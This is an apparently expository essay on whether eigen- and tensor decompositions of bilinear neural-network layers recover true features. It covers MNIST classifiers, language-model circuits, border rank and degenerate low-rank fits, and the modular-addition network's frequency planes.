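A joint decomposition looks for one set of directions whose squares account for both outputs. Writing Q₁ for the first output, we have Q₁ + Q₂ = 2aaᵀ and Q₁ − Q₂ = 2bbᵀ, so the features can be read off directly. An analyst would not normally know which combinations to try, but there is a standard calculation, which *Correlated Components Analysis* (2018) reviews. It solves

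Q₂w = μQ₁w

for vectors w and numbers μ. In the example, one solution is the direction perpendicular to b, with μ = 1, and the other is the direction perpendicular to a, with μ = −1. Multiplying these solutions by Q₁ gives a and b, up to scale. The two matrices form a tensor, and its two terms satisfy Kruskal's condition, since all three k-ranks are 2. The second output has therefore done the work that the right angle did before, without forcing the features apart.

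Using both outputs is not enough if the method still imposes right angles. When no meaningful output directions are available, Pearce and colleagues suggest a higher-order singular value decomposition. This method flattens the tensor into a matrix with one row per output, finds perpendicular output directions with an ordinary singular value decomposition, and splits the resulting interaction matrices into eigenvectors. In our example, Q₁ and Q₂ are already perpendicular when written as rows and have different norms, so the method returns Q₁ and Q₂, and then the same four eigenvectors as before.

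Nor does a successful joint decomposition of two outputs confirm that the layer works by squaring features. Gomes (2026), in *Simultaneous diagonalization via congruence*, gives exact conditions under which a single set of directions, not necessarily perpendicular, accounts for several symmetric matrices. If Q₁ is positive definite, meaning that xᵀQ₁x is positive for every nonzero x, the condition is

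Q_i Q₁⁻¹ Q_j = Q_j Q₁⁻¹ Q_i for every pair of outputs i and j.

This condition always holds with only two outputs, so testing the assumed form takes at least three. For instance, suppose the second output is the product 2(a·x)(b·x) instead of a difference of squares. Its matrix is abᵀ + baᵀ, and adding it to Q₁ or subtracting it from Q₁ gives the squares of a + b and a − b. The joint decomposition is exact and unique, but it again returns the bisector and its perpendicular. If the layer has all three outputs (the sum of squares, the difference and the product), the condition fails, which shows that no two directions can account for the whole layer.

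### Strokes, edges and regularisation

Pearce and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The classifier maps the 784 pixels of an image linearly to 512 numbers, passes them through a bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and computes a score for each of the ten digits with a final linear layer. Each digit has 512 eigenvectors, but only a small fraction have eigenvalues far from zero. The embedding weights map each eigenvector back to an image.

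Many of these images look sensible. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors mostly respond to evidence against the digit, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. In a second network, trained on pictures of clothing, the top eigenvectors respond to edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

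However, the two patterns for the top stroke of the 5 may not be separate detectors. A layer with detectors for several overlapping positions of the stroke would also produce perpendicular patterns, each mixing several detectors. Some eigenvectors can also only be understood together with others. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper on the method, the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The paper suggests that the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, cancels this effect.

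How sensible the eigenvectors look depends heavily on training. Without regularisation (changes to training that discourage overfitting), they put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image that are rarely active. Pearce and colleagues found that adding random noise to the inputs removed these weights and made the patterns look more like digits. As they raised the norm of the noise in steps from 0 to 1 (an average digit has a norm of about 0.3), test accuracy went from 97.6% to 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, shrank many eigenvalues towards zero but hardly changed the eigenvectors. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had little effect on either. The paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. The main text describes a lower-rank spectrum, but the appendix reports that noise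 increases the number and weight decay reduces it.

Networks with very different-looking eigenvectors can be almost equally accurate. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, noise between the layers raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, and adding weight decay as well made the patterns cleaner but returned accuracy to its original level. Some pixels are almost always blank in the test images, so accuracy can't show whether the weights on those pixels are reasonable. The eigenvectors do reveal unreasonable weights there, which makes them useful even if they are not separate steps in the network's computation.

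The patterns are also fairly reproducible. Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors of networks of the same size had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This rules out patterns that depend on the random starting weights, but the eigenvectors could still be mixtures of features. If every run learned features a and b, 60° apart and equally strong, the top eigenvector would be their bisector every time.

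The right angles between eigenvectors also depend on the choice of coordinates. The eigenvectors are perpendicular in the 512-dimensional space after the embedding, but not as images. Multiplying the embedding by an invertible matrix and adjusting L and R to compensate leaves every score unchanged but generally changes the eigenvectors and the images made from them. In the 60° example, an embedding that shrinks the input by a factor of √3 along the perpendicular eigenvector makes the two feature directions in the next layer perpendicular. If one feature is slightly stronger than the other, the eigenvectors then match the features. The same function can therefore give true factors in one set of coordinates and spurious ones in another.

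### Removing eigenvectors and attacking the classifier

Experiments that change the network or its input provide stronger evidence than the eigenvectors' appearance. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that a digit classifier with a 300-dimensional embedding loses less than 1% accuracy when it keeps only ten eigenvectors per digit, including both positive and negative ones. The layer's decisions therefore depend on a small part of its weights.

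This is good evidence for the subspace the ten eigenvectors span, but not for the individual directions. We can write the truncated Q as ten squares in infinitely many ways, all with the same accuracy. In the 60° example, keeping both eigenvectors preserves the output exactly, even though neither is a feature.

The classifier from the first section, trained to recognise images resembling one particular "1", comes closer to a test against a known answer. The eigenvector that computed this resemblance had an eigenvalue of 0.19, while the others had eigenvalues between −0.04 and 0.02 and seemed to reflect slight overfitting. The method succeeded here, but the rule has only one main direction, so requiring the eigenvectors to be at right angles could distort very little. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when two strong features overlap.

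Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, which are patterns that push the classifier towards a chosen digit when added to an image. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one of them could activate several others. To avoid this, they took ten top positive eigenvectors and, for each, computed a mask whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. The calculation needed no training and no runs of the network. The masks reduced accuracy more than randomly rearranged versions did, and caused more images to be misclassified as the chosen digit. In a network trained without noise, the masks worked even when they covered only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images.

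As interventions, these masks show that the classifier responds to the directions the eigenvectors identify, but a spurious factor could pass the same test. In the 60° example, an input of length 1 along the bisector produces an output of 1.5, while one along the real feature a produces only 1.25, so an attacker would do better with the bisector than with either real feature.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extended the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. In an agent trained to find cheese in a maze, keeping only the top eigenvector for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100%, even though many other eigenvalues were sizeable. But the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly tended to be uninformative, so eigenvectors that are sufficient for behaviour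 can still be hard to interpret.

They also found that keeping two eigenvectors per channel in the convolutional layers fully restored performance. This is because each channel multiplies two linear functions of the input, and the matrix of such a product has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, as their plots show. Keeping the two corresponding eigenvectors therefore leaves the layer unchanged.

### Products in a language model

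The same algebra matters for language models. A hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes a product (l·x)(r·x), but an eigendecomposition allows only squares. If l and r have equal length, it writes the product as

(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l + r)·x)² − ¼((l − r)·x)².

The eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of l and r, and neither l nor r appears on its own. This happens even if l and r are perpendicular, so the cause here is the restriction to squares, not the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular.

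Pearce and colleagues describe a circuit that fits this pattern, though they say they cherry-picked it. The circuit comes from a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the layer's input and output. One output feature, which they call "not good", activates after words such as "not" and promotes positive words. It responds when a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature occur together, but hardly at all to either alone. Its interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, which is close to what a product of two almost perpendicular readings would give.

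Pearce and colleagues interpret the two eigenvectors together rather than as separate concepts. In their account, a sentiment feature alone activates both about equally, so the effects cancel, and adding a negation breaks the balance. This explanation depends on the autoencoder's input features, which show what the eigenvectors combine. Predictions from just the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual activity of the "not good" feature when it was active, and 0.76 for large activations.

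They then measured how well a few eigenvectors predict each of many output features, using only inputs on which the feature was active. They did this in this model and in two larger ones trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector the correlation averaged about 0.65, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most features. These results suggest that many features depend on low-rank interactions. However, the measurements involved no intervention on the models, and a correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained.

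The result also depends on how good the output directions are. In the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The model's weights did not change, so the correlation rose entirely because the output directions u were different.

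### When different outputs share features

Pearce and colleagues argue for their method because it is exact. The eigenvectors come from the weights alone, reproduce the layer's computation completely, and have eigenvalues that rank their importance. Methods that rely on a dataset may fail on unfamiliar inputs, whereas the weights left out of a circuit might be used to prove bounds on what the circuit misses. Pearce and colleagues also argue that bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly. In a small story-writing model, the loss after equal training time was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU. Tarasov and colleagues object that a bilinear language model must be trained from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, by gradually removing its activation function during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss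 ended about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same training with its activation intact.

They also note that the method needs meaningful output directions and that nothing guarantees an eigenvector has a single meaning. They expect the requirement that eigenvectors be at right angles to each other to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large. *Weight-based Decomposition* adds that one feature could be split among several eigenvectors. As a possible remedy, the later paper suggests decomposing the tensor with sparse dictionary learning, which does not require right angles.

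This limit matters more because eigenvectors of different outputs can overlap, although those of a single output are perpendicular. For the digit classifier, listing the eigenvectors for all ten digits gives up to 5,120 terms, ten times the number of hidden units. This list is not a unique decomposition of the tensor in Kruskal's sense, because all the terms for one digit share an output vector. Overlapping patterns in the list may be different mixtures of the same underlying features. In our two-output example, both outputs use the same two features, but each eigenvector of Q₁ has a cosine of 0.71 with each eigenvector of Q₂ (ignoring signs). An analyst who interpreted the outputs separately would therefore count four features.

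Overlap is a reason to try a joint decomposition, although it doesn't prove that outputs share features. Oozeer and colleagues recommend comparing important eigenvectors across outputs for a similar reason, but they did not make this comparison.

Mistaking eigenvectors for features can also cause errors when editing a network. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* that, under idealised training, each perpendicular component of an interaction matrix develops independently. They infer that one can remove a component without disturbing the others, and report more selective removal than in ReLU networks on algebraic tasks. But the derivation covers only functions that are "orthogonally separable". In the 60° example, an engineer who deleted the bisector's term to remove only a would cut the response to an input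 along a from 1.25 to 0.125, and the response to an input along b would fall by the same amount.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) decompose a language model's activations, rather than a layer's weights, into quadratic units. In one version, the units draw on a shared set of directions that need not be perpendicular. They found units in Qwen 3.5 that combine several non-perpendicular directions, so the situation in our example does seem to occur in real models. Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual units agreed by only 15–50%, while the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Allowing non-perpendicular directions therefore doesn't by itself produce stable units. They leave the test of removing units to future work.

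### Layers with another activation

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to combine readable eigenvectors with better performance. Their activation, Signed Quadratic Shrink, replaces one of the two readings in a bilinear layer, z, by approximately

σ(z) = (z − 0.01 sgn z)/(1 + 0.5|z|),

where sgn z is the sign of z. On the clothing images, a network with this activation reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for a bilinear one and 86.8% for SwiGLU. On digits, all three were within 0.1 percentage points of one another.

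Abohwo and Mosen then computed eigenvectors from the weights as if the layer were bilinear. The resulting images again resembled digits and clothes. Their cosine similarity with a bilinear network's eigenvectors was about 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5.

But the decomposition is no longer exact because, as Tarasov and colleagues point out, a layer with a nonlinear activation has no such tensor representation. The interaction matrix replaces σ(z) with z, which is a reasonable approximation for small z. At z = 2, however, σ(z) is only about 1, half the value used in the matrix, and for larger z it levels off towards 2. The eigenvectors therefore describe a bilinear layer that approximates the real one, and the cosine similarities don't measure how much of the real layer's output this approximation reproduces. Abohwo and Mosen report no truncation or intervention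 that would measure this. A later section examines an alternative, which is to fit a quadratic formula to a nonlinear network's outputs and measure the error directly.

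## A small layer that has no best rank-two fit

Every fit so far had a best answer, even when its factors were wrong. Some layers have no best answer for a given number of terms: any fit can be improved, and the factors never settle. One such layer has two inputs, u and v, and two outputs:

y₁ = u² and y₂ = 2uv

Two bilinear hidden units compute the layer's outputs, u² and 2uv, exactly. One multiplies u by itself and writes the result to the first output. The other multiplies u by v and writes twice the product to the second. Both units read u, so Kruskal's condition fails, and the decomposition is in fact not unique. Units that compute u(u + v) and u(u − v) also produce both outputs exactly, because half their sum is u² and their difference is 2uv.

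### The part of the weights that does nothing

The weights A_kij and A_kji multiply the same number, x_i x_j, so only their sum affects the output. Symmetrising a layer means replacing both weights with their average. This removes the antisymmetric part, which changes sign when the two inputs are swapped. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that two layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts are equal.

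The idle, antisymmetric part can be large. If the cosine between a hidden unit's two reading directions is c, this part makes up (1 − c²)/2 of the unit's squared norm, which is half when the directions are perpendicular. In our layer, it accounts for 2 of the total squared norm of 5.

A low-rank fit to the raw weights counts errors in the idle part like any other errors, so it can use some of its terms to fit that part. Suppose a layer has inputs u, v and w. One hidden unit adds 3uv to the first output, another subtracts 3vu from it, and a third adds w² to the second output. The first two units cancel for every input, but the best two-term fit to the raw weights keeps them and drops the third. This fit outputs zero for every input, even though its residual is only 5.3% of the squared norm. Trained layers are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example is still a good reason to symmetrise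 before fitting.

Symmetrising has a price, however. A product of two different readings is one term in the raw tensor and two in the symmetrised one. With e₁ and e₂ for the output directions, and u and v now also standing for the input directions, our layer becomes

S = e₁⊗u⊗u + e₂⊗u⊗v + e₂⊗v⊗u,

which has squared norm 3. The eigenvalue test for 2×2×2 tensors used earlier gives a single eigenvalue, zero, with only one eigenvector, so the rank of S is three. The squares of u, u + v and u − v are enough to build it, since 2uv is half the difference between the last two.

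### Two squares that keep getting closer

Two squares cannot reproduce S, but they can come as close as we like, because

[(u + εv)² − u²]/ε = 2uv + εv².

u² also gives the first output, so the only error is the εv² term in the second. The residual is ε²/3 of the squared norm. A more balanced pair is u + δv and u − δv. The difference of their squares, divided by 2δ, is exactly 2uv, and the average of their squares is u² + δ²v².

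| Directions squared | Coefficients in the second output | Angle between directions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and u + 0.1v | ±10 | 5.7° | 0.33% |
| u and u + 0.01v | ±100 | 0.57° | 0.0033% |
| u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v | ±5 | 11.4° | 0.0033% |

Each of these fits meets Kruskal's condition, so its two terms are essentially unique as a decomposition of the fitted tensor. None is the best fit to the layer, because a smaller ε or δ always reduces the residual. No two-term fit has zero residual, since S has rank three.

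An analyst who read these factors would find two units that both detect nearly u and have large, opposite effects on the second output. The dependence on v appears only in the small difference between them. In the first fit, the norms of the two terms sum to almost 12 times the norm of the layer's tensor. The last two rows have the same residual but quite different directions, so the residual can't be used to choose between the two pairs.

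No number of terms gives this layer a unique best fit. With one term there are two tied best fits, which square directions 35° to either side of u and each explain 44% of the squared norm. With three terms there are infinitely many exact fits, since the squares of u, u + tv and u − tv work for any nonzero t.

### Why the terms grow

The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms whose sums come arbitrarily close to it. Our layer has rank three and border rank two. De Silva and Lim, crediting Joseph Landsberg, explain in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that a tensor like S is best understood as a derivative. The term 2uv is the rate at which u² changes as u moves in the direction of v. The difference between the two nearby squares, divided by a small step, approximates that rate.

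De Silva and Lim prove that if a three-index tensor is a limit of two-term sums but not such a sum itself, it must have rank three and the same form as S, with two independent directions on each index. With more terms, the limit's rank can exceed the number of terms by more than one. For example, four-term sums can converge to a tensor of rank six.

When weighted sums of r unit-length terms converge to a tensor of rank above r, at least two coefficients must grow without limit, with their terms cancelling each other. If all the coefficients stayed bounded, some subsequence of the terms and coefficients would converge, and the limit would be a sum of r terms. If only one coefficient grew without limit, nothing could cancel its term, and the sum would grow too. Researchers in psychometrics and chemometrics had already seen this pattern in their data and called it degeneracy.

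Choosing another metric does not avoid the problem. If every dimension is at least 2, then for each r from 2 up to the smallest dimension, some tensor of rank r + 1 has no best fit with r terms under any norm. The same example has no best fit under any measure of closeness that varies continuously with the weights.

### How common the problem is

Layers near ours can also lack a best two-term fit. Our layer lies on the border between rank two and rank three, which has zero volume, so almost any small change to its weights moves it off the border. The result depends on the direction of the change. Adding 0.01v² to the first output gives a layer with an exact and unique two-term decomposition, the balanced pair in the last row of the table. Subtracting 0.01v² gives a layer of rank three, and de Silva and Lim prove that no real 2×2×2 tensor of rank three has a best two-term fit under the ordinary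 squared error.

Most of these tensors are well away from the border. One example is the layer with outputs u² − v² and 2uv, the real and imaginary parts of (u + iv)². The residual of a two-term fit to this layer can approach 25% but never reach it. One way to approach 25% is to drop u² from the first output and approximate the rest, which is our original layer with u and v exchanged and one sign changed. So the terms can cancel even when the residual is large. Every layer close enough to this one also lacks a best two-term fit. Two complex terms, the squares of u + iv and u − iv, would fit it exactly, but a hidden unit with real weights cannot compute u + iv.

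*Typical ranks of random order-three tensors*, a 2024 paper, restates Göran Bergqvist's result that a 2×2×2 tensor with independent Gaussian entries has rank two with probability π/4 and rank three otherwise. About 21.5% of such tensors therefore have no best rank-two fit.

Symmetrising the slices first raises the share of tensors with rank three to 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. Symmetric 2×2 matrices form a three-dimensional space, in which the matrices with zero determinant form a cone whose sides are at 45° to its axis. The two slices of the tensor span a random plane through the tip of the cone, and the rank is three when the plane meets the cone only at its tip.

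Much less is known about larger tensors. *Rank probabilities for real random N×N×2 tensors* (Bergqvist and Forrester, 2011) gives a formula which implies that about 74% of random 4×4×2 tensors have rank five rather than four. But a rank-five tensor could still have a best four-term fit. De Silva and Lim prove that the set of tensors without a best two-term fit has positive volume at every size from 2×2×2 upwards. That volume can still be very small, and trained weights are not random draws, so we can't infer from these results what share of trained layers is affected.

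### The same trouble in regression, and what penalties do

Tensor regression predicts a number by multiplying each entry of a data tensor by a coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients form a tensor, which analysts often assume to be a sum of a few rank-one terms. Estimating a bilinear layer from samples of its inputs and outputs is a tensor regression problem, since the outputs are linear in the entries of A.

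*CP degeneracy in Tensor Regression* (Zhou, Wong and He, 2020) shows that the best estimate may again not exist. In that case, any sequence of estimates whose error approaches the infimum has terms that grow without limit. Under a mild condition on the data, the factors also become nearly linearly dependent.

They tested this on 5×5×5 coefficient tensors of the same derivative form as S, with 100 or 200 samples and 100,000 iterations per run. With two terms and no noise, their rule for detecting divergence flagged all 50 runs of ordinary least squares. All 50 runs also diverged with a penalty on the squared entries of the whole coefficient tensor. This makes sense because two huge terms that cancel have a modest sum, so a penalty on the sum does little to limit their size.

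Zhou and colleagues prove that penalising the factors does guarantee a best estimate. This holds for any positive penalty from a broad class, which includes the sum of the factors' squared entries and the sum of their absolute values. In the same experiment, the rule flagged only one run, which used the weakest penalty. They attribute the few such cases to errors by the rule, which extrapolates from a finite run.

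A penalty that guarantees a best fit also helps to choose its factors. We can see this in our layer by capping the norm of each term and looking for the best balanced pair, with directions at equal angles on either side of u:

- With a cap of 2, the directions are 31° apart and the residual is 0.2%.
- With a cap of 5, they are 11.6° apart and the residual is 0.0035%.
- With a cap of 50, they are only 1.1° apart.

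The cap sets these angles, and nothing in the layer corresponds to them. Raising the cap tenfold makes the angle about ten times smaller. Several random starts with the same cap could still all reach the same pair. Stopping the optimiser after a fixed number of steps has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is a form of regularisation whose effects need separate study.

Another remedy is to require the rank-one terms to be orthogonal, meaning that any two terms have perpendicular vectors on at least one index. *Rank properties and computational methods for orthogonal tensor decompositions* (Zeng, 2021) proves that a best fit then always exists. Orthogonal terms cannot cancel, because their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the sum.

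For our layer, the best orthogonal fit with two terms leaves 12.7% of the squared norm unexplained. One such fit squares directions 32° to either side of u, and two others, with the right angle on a different index, are equally good. Requiring orthogonality can also rule out a correct decomposition. Another of Zeng's results implies that the two overlapping features a and b from the earlier example have no exact orthogonal decomposition with two terms, although their ordinary two-term decomposition is exact and unique.

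De Silva and Lim prefer to accept limits of two-term sums as well as the sums themselves, and they call the result a weak solution. A weak solution always exists, and for our layer it is S itself, written in the derivative form. This form is more informative than a pair of huge squares because it shows the product uv explicitly. Even so, it determines only the direction u, because we can replace v by v + αu for any number α and compensate by changing the output vector of the u² term. De Silva and Lim describe the possible limits explicitly only for two-term fits and leave fits with more terms as an open question.

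They also reject settling for a good fit when there is no best one, because it is unclear what such a fit would approximate. That seems too strict for compressing a layer, where a residual of 0.0033% might be acceptable, but the objection is hard to answer if the aim is to interpret the factors.

### When a best fit is guaranteed

Low-rank fits often behave well in practice. Evert and De Lathauwer explain that the data people usually decompose is close to a tensor of low rank. The earlier guarantee, that a best fit exists and has a unique decomposition, holds within a computable distance of such a tensor.

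Under mild conditions, a tensor whose rank exceeds its border rank has a repeated eigenvalue with too few eigenvectors, as our layer did in the eigenvalue test. The proof uses this fact. For a tensor of rank r with well-separated eigenvalues, Evert and De Lathauwer calculate a safe distance, such that no smaller change to the tensor can make its eigenvalues collide. The measured tensor is this low-rank tensor plus noise. Its closest approximation among sums of r terms and their limits always exists, and lies no further from the low-rank tensor than twice the size of the noise. If the noise is less than half the safe distance, this approximation must therefore be a true sum of r terms.

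An analyst who does not know the true low-rank tensor can still use this guarantee by substituting the fitted tensor and treating the residual as the noise. For the balanced pair u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, the residual has norm 0.01, but the guarantee covers only norms up to about 0.005. Making δ smaller shrinks both numbers at the same rate, so the residual stays at about twice the limit, as it must for a layer that has no best fit.

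The guarantee is also narrow for layers that do have a best fit. The 7% margin given earlier for the two features at 60° is a share of the norm, or only about 0.5% of the squared norm. Many useful approximations of a layer leave a larger squared error than that. The guarantee also requires that the number of terms not exceed the size of the tensor on at least two of its indices, which excludes fits with more terms than the layer has inputs. A layer that fails these conditions may still have a best fit, but the analyst cannot be sure that the reported factors are more than the point where a penalty or an iteration limit stopped them from growing.

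## Modular addition, where each step uses a plane and not a direction

In the examples so far, each step of a layer's computation read its input along specific directions, and the difficulty was recovering them. Some networks instead compute with pairs of directions that only work together. The function then determines the plane containing each pair but not the directions within it, so any list of rank-one terms includes a choice of directions that the function does not determine.

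Modular addition is the best-understood case. The network receives two whole numbers m and n between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of m + n after division by p. With p = 113, for example, 100 and 20 give 7. Each number is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. The network then scores every possible answer q.

### Numbers as angles

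In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that a small transformer had learned for this task. It assigns the angle α = 2πkm/p to m and β = 2πkn/p to n, where the whole number k is the frequency. Adding the numbers adds the angles, and full turns of the circle take care of the remainder. The network works with the cosines and sines of the angles, which combine by two standard identities:

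cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = cos α sin β + sin α cos β

The score for an answer q with angle γ = 2πkq/p is cos(α + β − γ), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. With p = 113 and k = 1, the two nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so networks add the scores from several frequencies. If all 56 frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 56 and every other answer −0.5.

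### One frequency is a complex multiplication

Write x₁ and x₂ for the cosine and sine of α, and y₁ and y₂ for those of β. The two identities then give the outputs

x₁y₁ − x₂y₂ and x₁y₂ + x₂y₁,

which are the real and imaginary parts of (x₁ + ix₂)(y₁ + iy₂). Their tensor has size 2×2×2. In the eigenvalue test for tensors of this size, X₂X₁⁻¹ is a quarter turn with eigenvalues i and −i, so the tensor has rank three over the real numbers and rank two over the complex numbers. (It is the tensor of the earlier layer with outputs u² − v² and 2uv, so it has no best two-term fit.)

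Three real products are enough, by a trick usually credited to Gauss:

P = x₁y₁, Q = x₂y₂, R = (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂)

The real part is P − Q. Expanding R gives x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂, so the imaginary part is R − P − Q. For (3 + 2i)(1 + 4i), P, Q and R are 3, 8 and 25, which give −5 + 14i. Each of these products is a rank-one term that one bilinear hidden unit can compute.

If we rotate the first complex number by an angle ρ and the second by an angle σ before forming the three products, the result is rotated by ρ + σ, and rotating the output back by the same angle restores it. Each product still multiplies one reading of x by one reading of y, so every choice of ρ and σ gives an exact three-term decomposition. When both angles are 45°, the new products are proportional to x₁y₁, (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) and (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂), so only x₂y₂ has changed. Most other rotations change all three.

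The rotations account for only part of the freedom. Any three different directions can be used for reading x, as long as the directions for reading y are the same three turned by one common angle. Three products along these directions always suffice, and every exact three-term decomposition has this form. The family therefore has four free angles, three for the x directions and one for the common turn. The form follows because the three matrices uvᵀ, built from the reading directions u and v, must span a space that contains both slices of the tensor. Any such space consists of the matrices perpendicular to some fixed rotation matrix, and uvᵀ is perpendicular to that matrix only if the angle from u to v has a fixed value. Kruskal's condition cannot hold here, because it requires the k-ranks to total at least 8 for three terms, and vectors in a plane have a k-rank of at most 2, so the three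 k-ranks total at most 6.

The hidden units of a particular network have definite directions, but the tensor does not preserve them. Decomposing the tensor may return a different triple that reproduces the function exactly but matches none of the network's units.

### Why the planes are unique

The complex numbers show which part of the answer the function does determine. Let the entry of a p×p×p tensor be 1 when q is the correct answer for m and n, and 0 otherwise. This table of all the answers equals

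(1/p) Σ_k exp(2πik(m + n − q)/p),

with k running from 0 to p − 1. It is a sum of p complex rank-one terms. The vectors on each index form an invertible matrix, so all three k-ranks are p, and Kruskal's condition, 3p ≥ 2p + 2, holds. Over the complex numbers, the decomposition into frequencies is therefore essentially unique. In suitable coordinates it is an identity tensor, with ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies how training decomposes such tensors, and gives modular addition in networks with squares as the activation as its main motivation.

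A hidden unit with real weights can't compute one of these complex terms. But the terms for k and p − k are complex conjugates, so their sum is real. The real and imaginary parts of their vectors are a cosine wave and a sine wave over the p numbers, which span the plane for that frequency. Since the complex terms are unique, so are the planes. The same argument works for a network that uses only some of the frequencies.

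In 2008 Lieven De Lathauwer introduced a decomposition with pieces of this kind, called block terms. A block term consists of a subspace for each index and a small core tensor that determines how coordinates in those subspaces combine. For one frequency, each subspace is a plane and the core is the 2×2×2 tensor of complex multiplication. Changing the basis of a plane and adjusting the core to compensate leaves the block unchanged, so the decomposition is called unique when its subspaces and blocks are fixed up to order. De Lathauwer proved uniqueness under conditions that resemble Kruskal's but require independence of whole subspaces instead of single vectors.

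For p = 113, the full table is the sum of 56 unique planar blocks and one constant term. Each block can be split into three rank-one terms in more than one way, so 169 rank-one terms are enough to write the table exactly. A network that memorises every pair of numbers separately uses 12,769.

### How a tie-breaker chooses the directions

An analyst who fits rank-one terms to such a layer may still get a unique answer. Suppose the fit has a single term. For exact complex multiplication, any direction for x can be paired with any direction for y, and each pair explains 25% of the squared norm. If the weight on x₁y₁ in the real output is 1% too strong, x₁y₁ becomes the single best factor and explains 25.4%. If the same excess were on readings turned by 20°, the best factor would also turn by 20°. Its direction comes entirely from the 1% error, although the factor describes a quarter of the tensor.

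Different penalties break ties differently. In Gauss's triple and each of its rotations, the norms of the terms add up to about 4.8. With reading directions spaced 60° apart, the total falls to 4, the lowest possible for any exact decomposition. A penalty on this total would therefore select evenly spaced directions but leave the two overall rotations free.

A sparsity rule can go further. When the 113 weights that connect m to a hidden unit form a cosine wave of fixed height, the sum of their squares is the same for every phase, so ordinary weight decay doesn't favor any phase. The sum of their absolute values varies with the phase by about 0.01%, and is lowest when one weight is exactly zero. A penalty on absolute values would therefore reduce a continuous range of phases to 113 equally good ones, one for each number whose weight can be zero. An analyst might then look for a special property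 of the number with the zero weight, although any other number would have given the same penalty.

These examples are arguments from algebra. How far training itself breaks such ties is an empirical question.

### Phases and hidden units after training

Most of the evidence comes from two-layer networks with squares as the activation. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights for them. A hidden unit computes

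[cos(2πkm/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkn/p + φ₂)]²

and writes the result to the output as a cosine wave with phase φ₃, where φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. This rule is the pair of rotations from above, with the output compensating for both inputs. Squaring the sum produces the useful wave in m + n, but also unwanted ones, for example in 2m, 2n and m − n. Gromov chose φ₁ and φ₂ at random so that the unwanted waves nearly cancel when there are many hidden units, which makes the construction approximate.

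Gromov's trained networks had similar weights. Their values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with the optimiser AdamW than with plain gradient descent, while the individual phases looked roughly random. When the layer had more hidden units than there are frequencies, several units shared a frequency but had different phases. The trained phases were not completely arbitrary, because they cancelled the unwanted waves better than independent random phases did.

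A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units that maximise the margin, which is roughly the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong one for weights of a given size. In every such network, each hidden unit uses a single frequency and obeys Gromov's phase rule, and every frequency appears at least once. The phases must add up correctly, but the theorem does not specify their values.

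In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) counted the hidden units devoted to each frequency. The networks had 512 hidden units and trained for 10,000 passes through the data, with p equal to 23, 71 or 127. Almost every frequency ended up with a group of four or six units. About 95% of these groups factored into smaller pieces as Tian's theory predicts. Among the groups that factored this way, the share with four units rose from 47% at p = 23 to 83% at p = 127.

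From Gauss's trick, we would expect each frequency to need six hidden units, because the trick uses three products and each product of two readings takes two squares, as in the earlier language-model example. A group of four units leaves a constant offset in the outputs, but one frequency with six units can cancel the offsets of all the others. For p = 127, using six units for one frequency and four for each of the others takes 254 hidden units, compared with 378 if every frequency had six.

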